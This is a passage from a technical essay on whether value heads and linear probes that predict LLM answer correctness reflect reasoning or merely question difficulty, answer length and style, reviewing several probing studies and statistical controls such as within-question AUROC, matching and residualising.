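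With one answer per question, λ is zero, so even a high pooled AUROC cannot by itself show that the score depends on anything in the answer.

### Before the first token

Before the policy writes anything, the hidden state depends only on the question. Any score computed from it is the same for every answer the policy might write, so the score cannot reflect the reasoning in any of them. It may still be accurate, because the true continuation value V(s) is then the question's solvability. As the policy writes, V(s) rises in some answers and falls in others, but its average over all the answers to a question stays equal to the solvability.

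In the example above, the outcome label has a variance of 0.25. Differences in solvability between questions account for 0.16 of this, and differences between answers to the same question account for the other 0.09. A head that output only the solvability of each question would explain 64% of the variance in outcomes.

A head trained on outcomes should learn how solvable the question is, since solvability is a legitimate part of V(s). But solvability could also explain all of the head's success except the remaining 0.09, so only that 0.09 bears on the claim that the score tracks reasoning.

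An estimate of solvability is useful in its own right. Zhou and colleagues used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and certainty in the last 500 to weight each answer's vote. Their method used 17.6% as many tokens as a majority vote over 256 answers and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%.

### How models encode difficulty

The hidden states of many models contain information about how hard a question is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings from the hidden states just after the question. For problems from American school mathematics competitions, where the ratings came from students' results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. For grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark, where the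 ratings came from other language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a linear probe on the last token of a question could sort olympiad-style problems by their annotated difficulty.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.58 could come from the problems or from the source of the ratings, since both changed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by using the same competition problems to compare student difficulty with the model's own success rate. Their probes reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. The lowest figures are for GPT-OSS-20B, whose success rates they estimated from only five answers per question, so sampling noise explains part of the shortfall.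 But the correlation was only 0.64 even for two Qwen models with 50 answers per question. A head could therefore learn what students find hard more easily than what its own policy finds hard, and would then misjudge questions where the two differ.

Difficulty also changes with the policy. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe given only the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so much of the information was still there in a form a linear probe could not extract. Lugoloobi and Russell tracked a small model through reinforcement learning and found that probes for human difficulty improved, while probes for difficulty as rated by language models got worse.

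Much of this information is in the wording of the question. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, a linear model that saw only which words and phrases a problem contained reached a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before any answer, whether six models would be right. The AUROC on other trivia questions was 0.73 to 0.83. For five of the six models, a classifier did better using question embeddings from a separate model, without any access to the hidden states of the model whose success it predicted. (The probes transferred better to other factual questions, though hardly at all to GSM8K.)

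A probe can even predict whether a model will still handle a problem after it is changed, without training on correctness labels. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict how many tokens a reference model would write. They used this prediction to guess whether a model that had solved a problem would still handle it after someone reworded it or added a contradictory premise. The guess was right in 28 of 34 cases, compared with 24 for a rule based on the problem's length and 18 for a constant guess per model. But they had used the same 34 cases to decide that models handle changes better on easier problems, and the relation reversed on a second set of problems.

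### A high AUROC without reading the answer

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported that linear probes could predict after only a few tokens of reasoning whether an answer would be correct. David interpreted this as an early internal self-assessment by the model. Bulut tested whether problem difficulty could explain this predictability instead.

The first check used 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each answer by the success rate of the other answers to the same problem, without using the text of the question or the answer. For 92% of the problems, that rate came from only one other answer. The AUROC was still 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes.

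Bulut then rebuilt David's experiment on 128 problems, with 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter model. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. When Bulut compared answers to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect answers, the same probe's AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. This within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. Bulut interprets these results to mean that the early hidden states still carry information about the question, which weakens as the answer gets longer.

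A probe trained on pooled data might miss a faint signal about individual answers, because differences between questions dominate its training. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state from those of its answers and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. When Bulut fitted a separate probe to each problem, the signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failing answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had given them without reasoning.

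Bulut also tested, under rules fixed in advance, whether the first 512 tokens add predictive information beyond features of the question. On held-out problems, the question features alone had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures of the model's early activity raised it to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which includes zero but leaves a moderate effect possible.

Bulut's strongest result covers one model, one subject and the first 512 tokens. Value heads may have more information to use later in a response. Zhou and colleagues found that token certainty in short opening stretches of a response already ranked questions by difficulty, but was close to chance at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The within-question signal grew towards the end of the response, and reached an average AUROC of 0.633 when they scored only the tokens of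 the final answer. A trained head could do better or worse than token certainty.

### Kirin's probe and its rivals

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested one claim about a probe against several rival explanations. Kirin posted the paper in July 2026 and rewrote it in November after finding faults in the earlier tests. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. The main task, Horizon Logic, gives facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question.

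In the earlier tests, the probe read everything before the line "FINAL ANSWER". On 680 logic questions, a baseline of answer length and token confidence (the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote) had an AUROC of 0.652, compared to 0.763 with hidden states. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.731 and 0.797. Kirin had described the result as a prediction made strictly before the answer.

An audit showed that this description was wrong. Of 1,557 logic answers, 56% stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. In other cases the model wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER" template before it began to reason, so the cut removed the reasoning.

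The GSM8K labels were faulty too. To keep the correct number out of the text, Kirin had ended each text where that number first appeared, so the end of the text depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict. Many answers were also counted as wrong because they hit the 224-token limit. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, the procedure marked 60.6% of the answers correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Of 2,400 answers, 747 were right but labelled as wrong. A probe trained on such labels could do well just by predicting which answers would run long.

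For the new test, Kirin generated answers to 599 logic questions, and the probe used only the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin chose this cutoff without looking at the labels. It was the longest at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated one by that point. On the remaining 412 held-out answers, 45 of which were wrong, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

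The obvious alternative explanation was that the head only tracks how hard a question is. Proof depth (the number of rule applications a question needs) and prompt length together reached 0.686. Because Kirin ran that check after seeing the result, a second test used 1,164 harder questions and an analysis fixed in advance. Its baseline combined token confidence with six properties of each question: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

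| Questions | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set | The same, plus six question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
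| Second set | The same, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

The fall from 0.243 to 0.053 overstates the effect of the question features, because the questions changed as well. On the second set alone, the gain fell from 0.153 to 0.053. Between these two rows, Kirin also fixed a fault in the combined probe. The old version compressed a few baseline features together with 24,576 numbers from the hidden states and gave the baseline almost no weight, which is why "both" equals "hidden states alone" in the first two rows. Comparing the hidden states alone with the baseline avoids this problem, and on the second set their lead fell from 0.153 to 0.002 when question features were added to the baseline.

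The gain of 0.053 is unresolved under the rule Kirin set in advance. It also depends on how the software divides the questions for cross-validation. Over 31 random divisions, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and its interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

Kirin included the correct option in the baseline, even though nobody knows it for a new question, because the hidden states already carried it. In the first set, a probe was trained to predict which option an answer would choose. 48 tokens into the answers that turned out wrong, it picked the correct option for 69.7% of them and the option they actually chose for only 17.4%. Most of the training answers were correct, so the probe had mainly learned to find the correct option. Even so, the probe got more information from the hidden states about the question than about how a failing answer would end.

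Comparing answers to the same question gave a clearer result, which solvability cannot explain because it is the same for both answers. On the second set, the probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Over all 237 such pairs, each scored by a probe that had not trained on that question, the figure was 71%. On the first set, it was 68% of 209 pairs.

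Timing can explain much of these results. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer committed to a conclusion first, almost always after the 48 tokens that the probe read. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. A rule that always preferred the answer that committed later would have been right 78% of the time, more often than the probe. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. Haste can be a symptom of poor reasoning, but it is not an invalid step, and a head that relied on it would give a low score to a short, valid proof. Kirin ran the timing checks after seeing the result, and the 52 pairs in which the correct answer committed first are too few to show whether the probe works there.

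The visible text also contained much of the signal. A fine-tuned text classifier that read the same prompt and 48 tokens ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly. Across questions, it did about as well as the probe on both sets. On the first set, however, the classifier's AUROC dropped from 0.770 to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by its first conclusion instead of its last.

The evidence is weaker outside the logic task and this one model. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 same-question pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance as well as a modest effect, and Kirin calls both results unresolved. The second model had often written little reasoning by the 32-token cut because it was still adding invented options to the list in the prompt.

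Picking the best of several finished answers is another comparison within a question, and a head that tracked only solvability would do no better than chance. On 39 questions with mixed results, a probe applied to whole answers picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line did so 35 times, largely by avoiding answers that never reached a conclusion. Kirin then resampled until every answer reached a conclusion. On 32 mixed questions, the probe was right 27 times and the simple selector 24 times, with 20.7 expected by chance. The difference between the probe and the simple selector is too small to settle whether the hidden states helped.

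Kirin also compared the four passes through the layers, using probes that ranked finished answers from five domains. At layer 8, the probe picked a best answer 40% of the time after the first pass and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. Kirin also tried to improve the model's answers by steering its hidden states, but none of the attempts worked.

### Controlling for difficulty with a noisy measure

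Under the minimum standard set by *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden states is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best baseline built from prompt features. Kirin's second test meets this standard in form. But even a large and certain gain over the question features would not have ruled out solvability as the explanation, because proof depth and prompt length measure solvability imperfectly.

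*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and in simulated data for 120 days they have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33. The ratings have a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflects the real temperature and the rest is error. Two days with the same rating can therefore differ in temperature, and this difference links ice cream sales to deaths. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, an analyst controlling for the ratings would have found a spurious link 92% of the time.

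The same can happen with a value head. Suppose that, across questions, the head's average score has a correlation of 0.55 with the policy's success rate and 0.60 with a measure of difficulty, while the success rate and the difficulty measure have a correlation of 0.70. (The measure is scored so that easier questions get higher values.) The partial correlation between the head and the success rate, with measured difficulty held fixed, is

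(0.55 − 0.60 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.13 / 0.571 ≈ 0.23.

A researcher might conclude that the head measures something beyond difficulty. But suppose the difficulty measure has a reliability of 0.8. Random error weakens its correlations by a factor of √0.8, so the correlations with true difficulty are 0.60/√0.8 ≈ 0.671 and 0.70/√0.8 ≈ 0.783. The partial correlation becomes

(0.55 − 0.671 × 0.783) / √((1 − 0.671²)(1 − 0.783²)) ≈ 0.025 / 0.462 ≈ 0.05.

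At a reliability of about 0.76, nothing would be left.

A reliability of 0.8 is realistic. If the solvabilities in a set of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the success rate over K independent rollouts has a reliability of K/(K + 2). One rollout gives a reliability of one third, 8 give 0.8, and 38 give 0.95. Ratings based on students' results may have little random error, but they measure difficulty for students rather than for the policy. The correction above does not apply to them, since it assumes that the errors are unrelated to both the head's score and the policy's success.

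Westfall and Yarkoni show that more data makes false conclusions more likely. A larger sample measures the leftover confounding more precisely without reducing it, so the confounding more often looks statistically significant. With 3,000 cases, correlations of 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.8, the false positive rate is 16% instead of the intended 5%. With reliabilities of 0.4, it is 48%. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error explicitly. When the reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. In the example, the conclusion would change as the assumed reliability falls from 1 to 0.76.

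### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing answers to the same question avoids the problem, because solvability is then the same for both answers and doesn't need to be measured. This requires several answers per question, with at least one correct and one incorrect. If the policy solves a question 90% of the time, four answers have a 34% chance of including both kinds, and sixteen have an 81% chance. Even then, very easy and very hard questions are mostly excluded. Zhou and colleagues had both kinds of answer for 865 of 1,290 model-question pairs, and Bulut could use only 22 of 128 problems despite having 256 answers to each. The result therefore applies mainly to questions that the policy solves only some of the time.

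All answers to a question should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the probe cannot recognise a test question from training. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because related items were on both sides. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole questions instead of single answers, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. Bulut's within-problem test, for example, used 5,632 answers from only 22 problems.

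The researcher then computes the AUROC separately for each question and averages the results. The choice of weights can matter, because weighting by pairs gives more influence to questions with many correct and incorrect answers. In Bulut's test, weighting each question by its number of failures gave 0.496 and weighting by pairs gave 0.515. Both are consistent with chance, but a stronger effect in a few questions could make the two averages diverge.

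A new probe should also have a fair chance to find a signal within questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by a diffusion process, subtracts each question's average hidden state before training and keeps all attempts at a question in the same fold. For a linear probe, the subtraction matters only in training, because at test time it shifts the scores of all answers to a question equally and leaves their order unchanged. The study chooses the best of all layers using the same scores it reports, which makes the result look better than it would on new questions. Choosing the layer on separate questions would avoid this.

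If the value head is already trained, the test needs no further training. The researcher can score each answer after, say, 0, 50, 100 and 200 tokens and compute the within-question AUROC at each point. At 0 tokens the AUROC must be exactly 0.5 because the answers have not yet diverged, so any other value means there is a mistake in the analysis. A later rise in AUROC shows where the score starts to depend on the particular answer. The researcher should also mark where each answer first states its conclusion, because if the head separates answers only after that point, its scores may depend on the conclusion.

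## Is it reading length?

Comparing answers to the same question controls for how solvable the question is, but the answers can still differ greatly in length. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a value head can rank answers well by estimating how long each will be. Length can affect the value estimate through the policy's tendencies, the grading of unfinished answers, the training target and the critic's starting weights.

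### How length gets into a value estimate

Longer answers are more often wrong on many models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found this pattern on six mathematics benchmarks, especially in answers beyond 10,000 tokens. It was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models fine-tuned on worked solutions. A value head trained on such answers can reduce its loss by giving low scores to prefixes that look likely to run long.

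Token limits add to this. In the same tests, answers close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong because the policy ran out of tokens. The trend also held among complete answers, so the limit does not explain all of it. Tighter limits do more damage, as with Kirin's mislabelled GSM8K answers. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) shows how much ability a limit can hide. Cutting off a small model's answers to grade-school problems, and counting every unfinished one as wrong, gave an accuracy of about 6% at an average length of roughly 200 tokens. Steering the same model towards shorter answers gave about 63% at the same average length. If the limit also applies when people use the model, running out of tokens is a real part of the continuation value. If it applies only during grading, the head learns to predict failures that the grading created.

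Discounting makes the value head's target depend on length. With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward n tokens away is multiplied by γⁿ, so the head estimates the average of γⁿY instead of the average of the outcome label Y. With γ = 0.999, a 90% chance of success 1,000 tokens away has a value of 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33, while a 50% chance 200 tokens away has a value of 0.5 × 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41. A perfectly trained head would therefore give a higher score to the prefix that is much more likely to fail. The value halves every 693 tokens, so certain success 10,000 tokens away has a value below 0.0001. Setting γ to 1 removes this effect.

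The critic's starting weights can also tie its score to position. Trainers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. The critic's estimate then rises as the answer grows, regardless of the reasoning, which gives tokens undeserved credit. VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), a 2025 variant of PPO for long answers, corrects this by first training the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its estimates match the outcomes. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the others because it favours long prefixes.

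### How well length alone predicts correctness

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from eight open models and scored each answer by its length alone, ranking shorter answers higher. The AUROC was between 0.757 and 0.965 on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, depending on the model and benchmark, but only between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500 it was between 0.838 and 0.929, within the range Bulut gives for published correctness probes.

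Earlier work had attributed the predictive power of length to reasoning training. Althoubi expected the same but found no difference on MATH-500, where length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The highest AUROC came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes this to the answer format. Answers to multiple-choice questions vary little in length, while in competition mathematics length varies widely with difficulty. Length is therefore partly another measure of solvability, and a pooled AUROC cannot separate the two.

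The shape of the relation between length and correctness also differs between models. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sampled three answers to each of 150 MATH-500 problems from four reasoning models and sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by length. The table gives the percentage correct in each group, from shortest to longest.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
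|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 62 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 51 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 | 84 | 80 | 93 | 80 | 73 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 76 | 69 | 84 |

For the first two models, accuracy collapses among the longest answers. Qwen3's accuracy falls from 100% in the second group to 69% in the ninth before recovering, though Zhai and colleagues call it essentially flat. Each group has only 45 answers, so differences of five or ten points mean little. Zhai and colleagues conclude that unusually long answers indicate difficulty for DeepSeek-R1 but only a stylistic habit for Qwen3. However, each group contains different questions, and the groups with longer answers presumably have more of the hard ones.

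The token limit may also contribute. Zhai and colleagues report a cap of 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest tenth averaged 8,898 words, so the stated cap cannot have restricted that model's reasoning. If it did restrict the other models, part of the contrast in the last column comes from the cap.

The relation between length and correctness can even reverse within a single question, as it did in two of the problems in Bulut's test. A head that had learned from pooled data to score longer answers lower would rank the answers to those problems backwards.

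### Reading the length of an unfinished answer

Final length could influence a head's score even when the head is given only a prefix, because hidden states contain a good estimate of how long the answer will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on frozen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens remained, using only answers that ended naturally.

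On five datasets of ordinary questions, the probe's average error at the end of the prompt was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the probe's error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of that improvement, so much of the information comes from the wording of the question.

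The estimate usually improves during the answer. On the same data, a probe applied at every token had an average error of 37 tokens, while a countdown from the estimate at the prompt had an average error of 44. The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Merzouk and colleagues also looked at what happens when a model interrupts itself. The token "Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 GSM8K answers by Qwen3-4B. The probe's estimate of remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at those points, compared with a fall of 0.7 at matched positions elsewhere. The test does not show whether the probe detected that more work was coming or simply put a large weight on the word "Wait".

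Zhang and colleagues built a value head whose only subject is length. It has the same form as a head for correctness, with one output at every token, but each token costs 1 − γ and the final answer earns nothing. If an answer has L tokens, the target after t of them is

G = −(1 − γ^(L−t)),

which is near 0 when the answer is almost finished and near −1 when much remains. Adding 1 gives γ^(L−t), the same factor by which discounting shrinks a reward at the end. For a policy that always succeeded, a discounted value head and this length head would therefore learn the same thing, apart from the constant.

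The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, predicted typical answer length from the prompt alone with an average relative error of 9.8% in mathematics, 14.9% in code and 17.1% in general instructions. During an answer, the expected length often jumped at words such as "wait", "but" and "try", and often fell at "therefore", "clearly" and tick-mark emojis.

If long answers tend to fail, the scores of a head that estimated only remaining length would drop at "wait" and rise at "therefore", where a reader would also expect a correctness score to move. The head would seem to have detected a mistake and then its repair, even though it was trained without any information about correctness.

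### A changing mix of questions

Length also affects which answers a researcher can test. David drew 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH dataset, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and declined at later positions. All 1,500 answers were available at token 4, but only 566 were available at token 512 because the shorter answers, mostly to easy problems, had already ended.

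The AUROC can fall just because the mix of questions changes, even if the score and the success rates stay the same. Suppose a score indicates only whether a problem is easy or hard. At token 4, 73% of the correct answers are to easy problems and 82% of the incorrect ones are to hard problems, so the AUROC is the average of the two, about 0.77. If only 10% of the answers remaining at a later token are to easy problems, and the success rates are unchanged, those shares become 23% and 98%, and the AUROC falls to 0.60.

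David attributes the decline to this selection and notes that the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within the easy and hard groups. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the early signal was self-assessment, because even within the hard group some problems are harder than others. Following the same answers from start to finish would keep the mix fixed, though the result would apply only to answers long enough to reach the last position.

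David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens and does not say how unfinished ones were labelled. The reported success rates imply that about 620 of the 1,500 answers were wrong, and 566 answers reached token 512. If unfinished answers counted as wrong, they could make up most of the failures, and the probe could succeed by predicting which answers would run past the limit. David's baseline of prefix length and token entropy, which reached an AUROC of at most 0.59, does not rule this out. The relevant quantity is how many tokens are still to come, and prefixes cut at token 8 all have the same length regardless of it.

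### Matching, stratifying and residualising

Matching means pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one of nearly the same length and checking which gets the higher score. It needs no assumption about how the score depends on length, but it does need correct and incorrect answers of similar length, which sometimes don't exist. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, compared a model's behaviour under different prompts on yes/no questions. With one prompt, nearly every answer had 5 or 6 tokens, and with the others, at least 95% had more than 100. Answers on opposite sides of that gap could not be matched by length. A regression would still give a result, but only by extrapolating to lengths that do not occur.

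Stratifying sorts answers into bands by length, computes the AUROC in each band and averages the results. It keeps more of the data than matching but assumes that length hardly matters within a band. If one band holds everything over 1,000 tokens, answers of 1,100 and 6,000 tokens count as equally long, but a head that relies on length can still score them differently. Narrower bands reduce this problem but may leave few bands with both correct and incorrect answers.

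Residualising regresses the score, or each component of the hidden state, on length and keeps the part that length does not predict. It uses all the data, but it assumes that the regression has the right shape. Suppose answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens are equally common, and one component of the hidden state is 1, 0 and 1 at those lengths. The straight line that best fits these points is flat, so linear residualising removes nothing, although the component depends only on length. If medium-length answers are the most likely to be right, as they were for DeepSeek-R1, a probe can still use the component to predict correctness.

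Residualising on length can expose a hidden dependence on it when the fitted shape is adequate. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, but longer answers contain more of these words, and removing the part of the count predicted by length reduced the AUROC to 0.474.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied this correction to a probe that used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first program would pass its tests. On 444 programming tasks, the probe's average AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881. Di Cicco then regressed each of the hidden state's 2,560 components on prompt length, using only the training tasks, and removed the predicted part. The AUROC fell to 0.842, while prompt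 length alone reached 0.657. Non-linear models of prompt length did no better, so prompt length is unlikely to explain the remaining accuracy.

But the probe could still be using answer length, which is different from prompt length. Di Cicco capped each program at 1,024 tokens, and the probe could be predicting which answers would reach that cap, since Merzouk and colleagues found that the hidden state at this position contains an estimate of answer length. The probe could also be predicting difficulty, because the tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers and the analysis did not control for tier. Its score cannot reflect the reasoning itself because it is computed before the first token of the answer.

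### When the corrections disagree

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how much a result can depend on the choice of length correction. They study the path of the hidden states during an answer, not a value head. They measure the path's directness, the straight-line distance from the first hidden state to the last divided by the distance travelled along the path. Long paths mechanically tend to be less direct. A random walk of N equal steps typically ends about √N steps from its start, so its directness falls as 1/√N, even though every step is of the same kind.

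On competitive programming problems, harder problems had less direct paths, with a median correlation of −0.73 across six reasoning models. After Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on the logarithm of answer length, the median became +0.41, compared with −0.04 for comparable models without reasoning training. The difference between the two kinds of model was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and almost vanished in logical satisfiability problems (+0.26 and +0.24).

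They then repeated the analysis with other corrections. Regressing on 1/√N instead of log N gave almost the same ranking of models (rank correlation 0.96). Using logarithms of both directness and length gave a ranking unrelated to the original (−0.003), and comparing answers within length bands tended to reverse the original order (−0.62). The difference between reasoning models and the others remained under all four corrections, but its size varied.

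A second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, gave more consistent rankings, but the effect itself was not stable. In the reasoning models, the measure's median correlation with difficulty shrank from about −0.50 under the first correction to −0.02 within length bands.

The arithmetic of residualising explains why the result can be so sensitive. Suppose directness has a correlation of −0.73 with difficulty and −0.95 with length, while length has a correlation of 0.90 with difficulty. After the part of directness predicted by length is gone, its correlation with difficulty is

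(−0.73 + 0.90 × 0.95) / √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.125 / 0.312 ≈ +0.40.

If length and difficulty were correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.90, the result would be −0.21. The numerator is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in how the analysis represents length can change the sign. The same can happen to a value head whose scores depend heavily on length.

Matching and regression can disagree without either being wrong, because matching describes only the lengths at which both correct and incorrect answers occur, while regression averages over all lengths. If a head separates correct from incorrect short answers but fails on long ones, the two methods should give different results. Plotting AUROC against length would show this pattern directly.

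### Length as a confounder or a consequence

All three methods treat length as a nuisance, which it often is. A hard question can make answers both longer and more likely to fail, even if the length itself does no harm. Some of the extra text may also contribute nothing to the answer. When Zhai and colleagues cut correct answers short and made the model respond immediately, the first step was typically enough for it to give the right answer in most of their tests. (They did not test the question with no reasoning, so in some cases the model may not have needed even that step.) A head that lowered its score because of such padding would be responding to something irrelevant.

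But bad reasoning can itself make an answer long. A policy that starts on the wrong approach may hit a contradiction, go back and try again. Length is then a consequence of what the head is supposed to measure, so correcting for length removes real signal. Singh and colleagues faced this problem with a score meant to detect hidden reasoning. Before they corrected for length, the score was significantly positive in five of eight control tests on simple arithmetic and factual questions, which should need no multi-step reasoning. After the correction, it was significantly positive in only one. The correction removed an artefact, but Singh and colleagues warn that it would also remove real signal if hidden reasoning made the answers longer.

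An example shows what a corrected result can reveal. Suppose independent judges rate the quality of the reasoning, and quality has a correlation of −0.8 with length because bad reasoning wanders. One head responds to quality, with some noise, and has a correlation of 0.6 with it. Another responds only to length and also has a correlation of 0.6 with quality. With length held fixed, the second head's correlation with quality drops to zero. The first head's becomes

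(0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.41,

where −0.48 is its correlation with length. The first head loses about a third of its correlation without ever having used length.

A drop in the signal after correcting for length is therefore weak evidence that a head reads length. Even a drop to zero can be ambiguous, because a head might detect bad reasoning by its abandoned attempts. If those attempts account for nearly all the extra length, the correction would remove nearly all of the head's signal. A signal that survives a well-fitted correction is good evidence that the head reads something other than length.

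Partway through an answer, the head can respond only to the length that the policy is likely to produce. The final token count is exact, but it measures this expected length with error. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each GSM8K prompt from Llama-3.1-8B, the lengths typically differed from the prompt's median by 30 to 35 tokens. Controlling for the length of one answer therefore doesn't fully control for expected length, just as a noisy difficulty rating doesn't fully control for difficulty. Averaging the lengths of several rollouts from the same prefix would reduce the error.

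A researcher can also compare the value head with the length head of Zhang and colleagues. Both heads would score pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, cut at the same token. The most useful pairs are those where the length head predicts that the correct answer will be longer. A value head that had learned only that long answers fail would rank most of these pairs wrongly. If it still ranked the correct answer higher, it would have to be using something other than expected length, though that could be the wording of the text.

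## Is it reading style, or text that any reader could see?

The style of an answer can predict whether it is correct, even if nobody checks the argument. Style here means hedging ("maybe", "I suspect"), words of verification and backtracking ("let me check", "wait"), formatting and fluency. A value head could rely on these features rather than on the reasoning. It could also follow the reasoning but get nothing from the hidden states that another program couldn't get from the text.

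### How style comes to predict correctness

Policies tend to hedge when they have not found an approach that works, so hedging often goes with failure. Li, Fan and colleagues (*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, 2025) used GPT-5 to sort the sentences of mathematical solutions into eight kinds, including exploring, verifying and monitoring progress. The words "maybe" and "suspect" were typical of exploring. They fitted a logistic regression to predict correctness in 500 answers from five reasoning models. The share of text spent exploring had the coefficient with the largest magnitude, −0.54, and the share spent verifying had +0.21.

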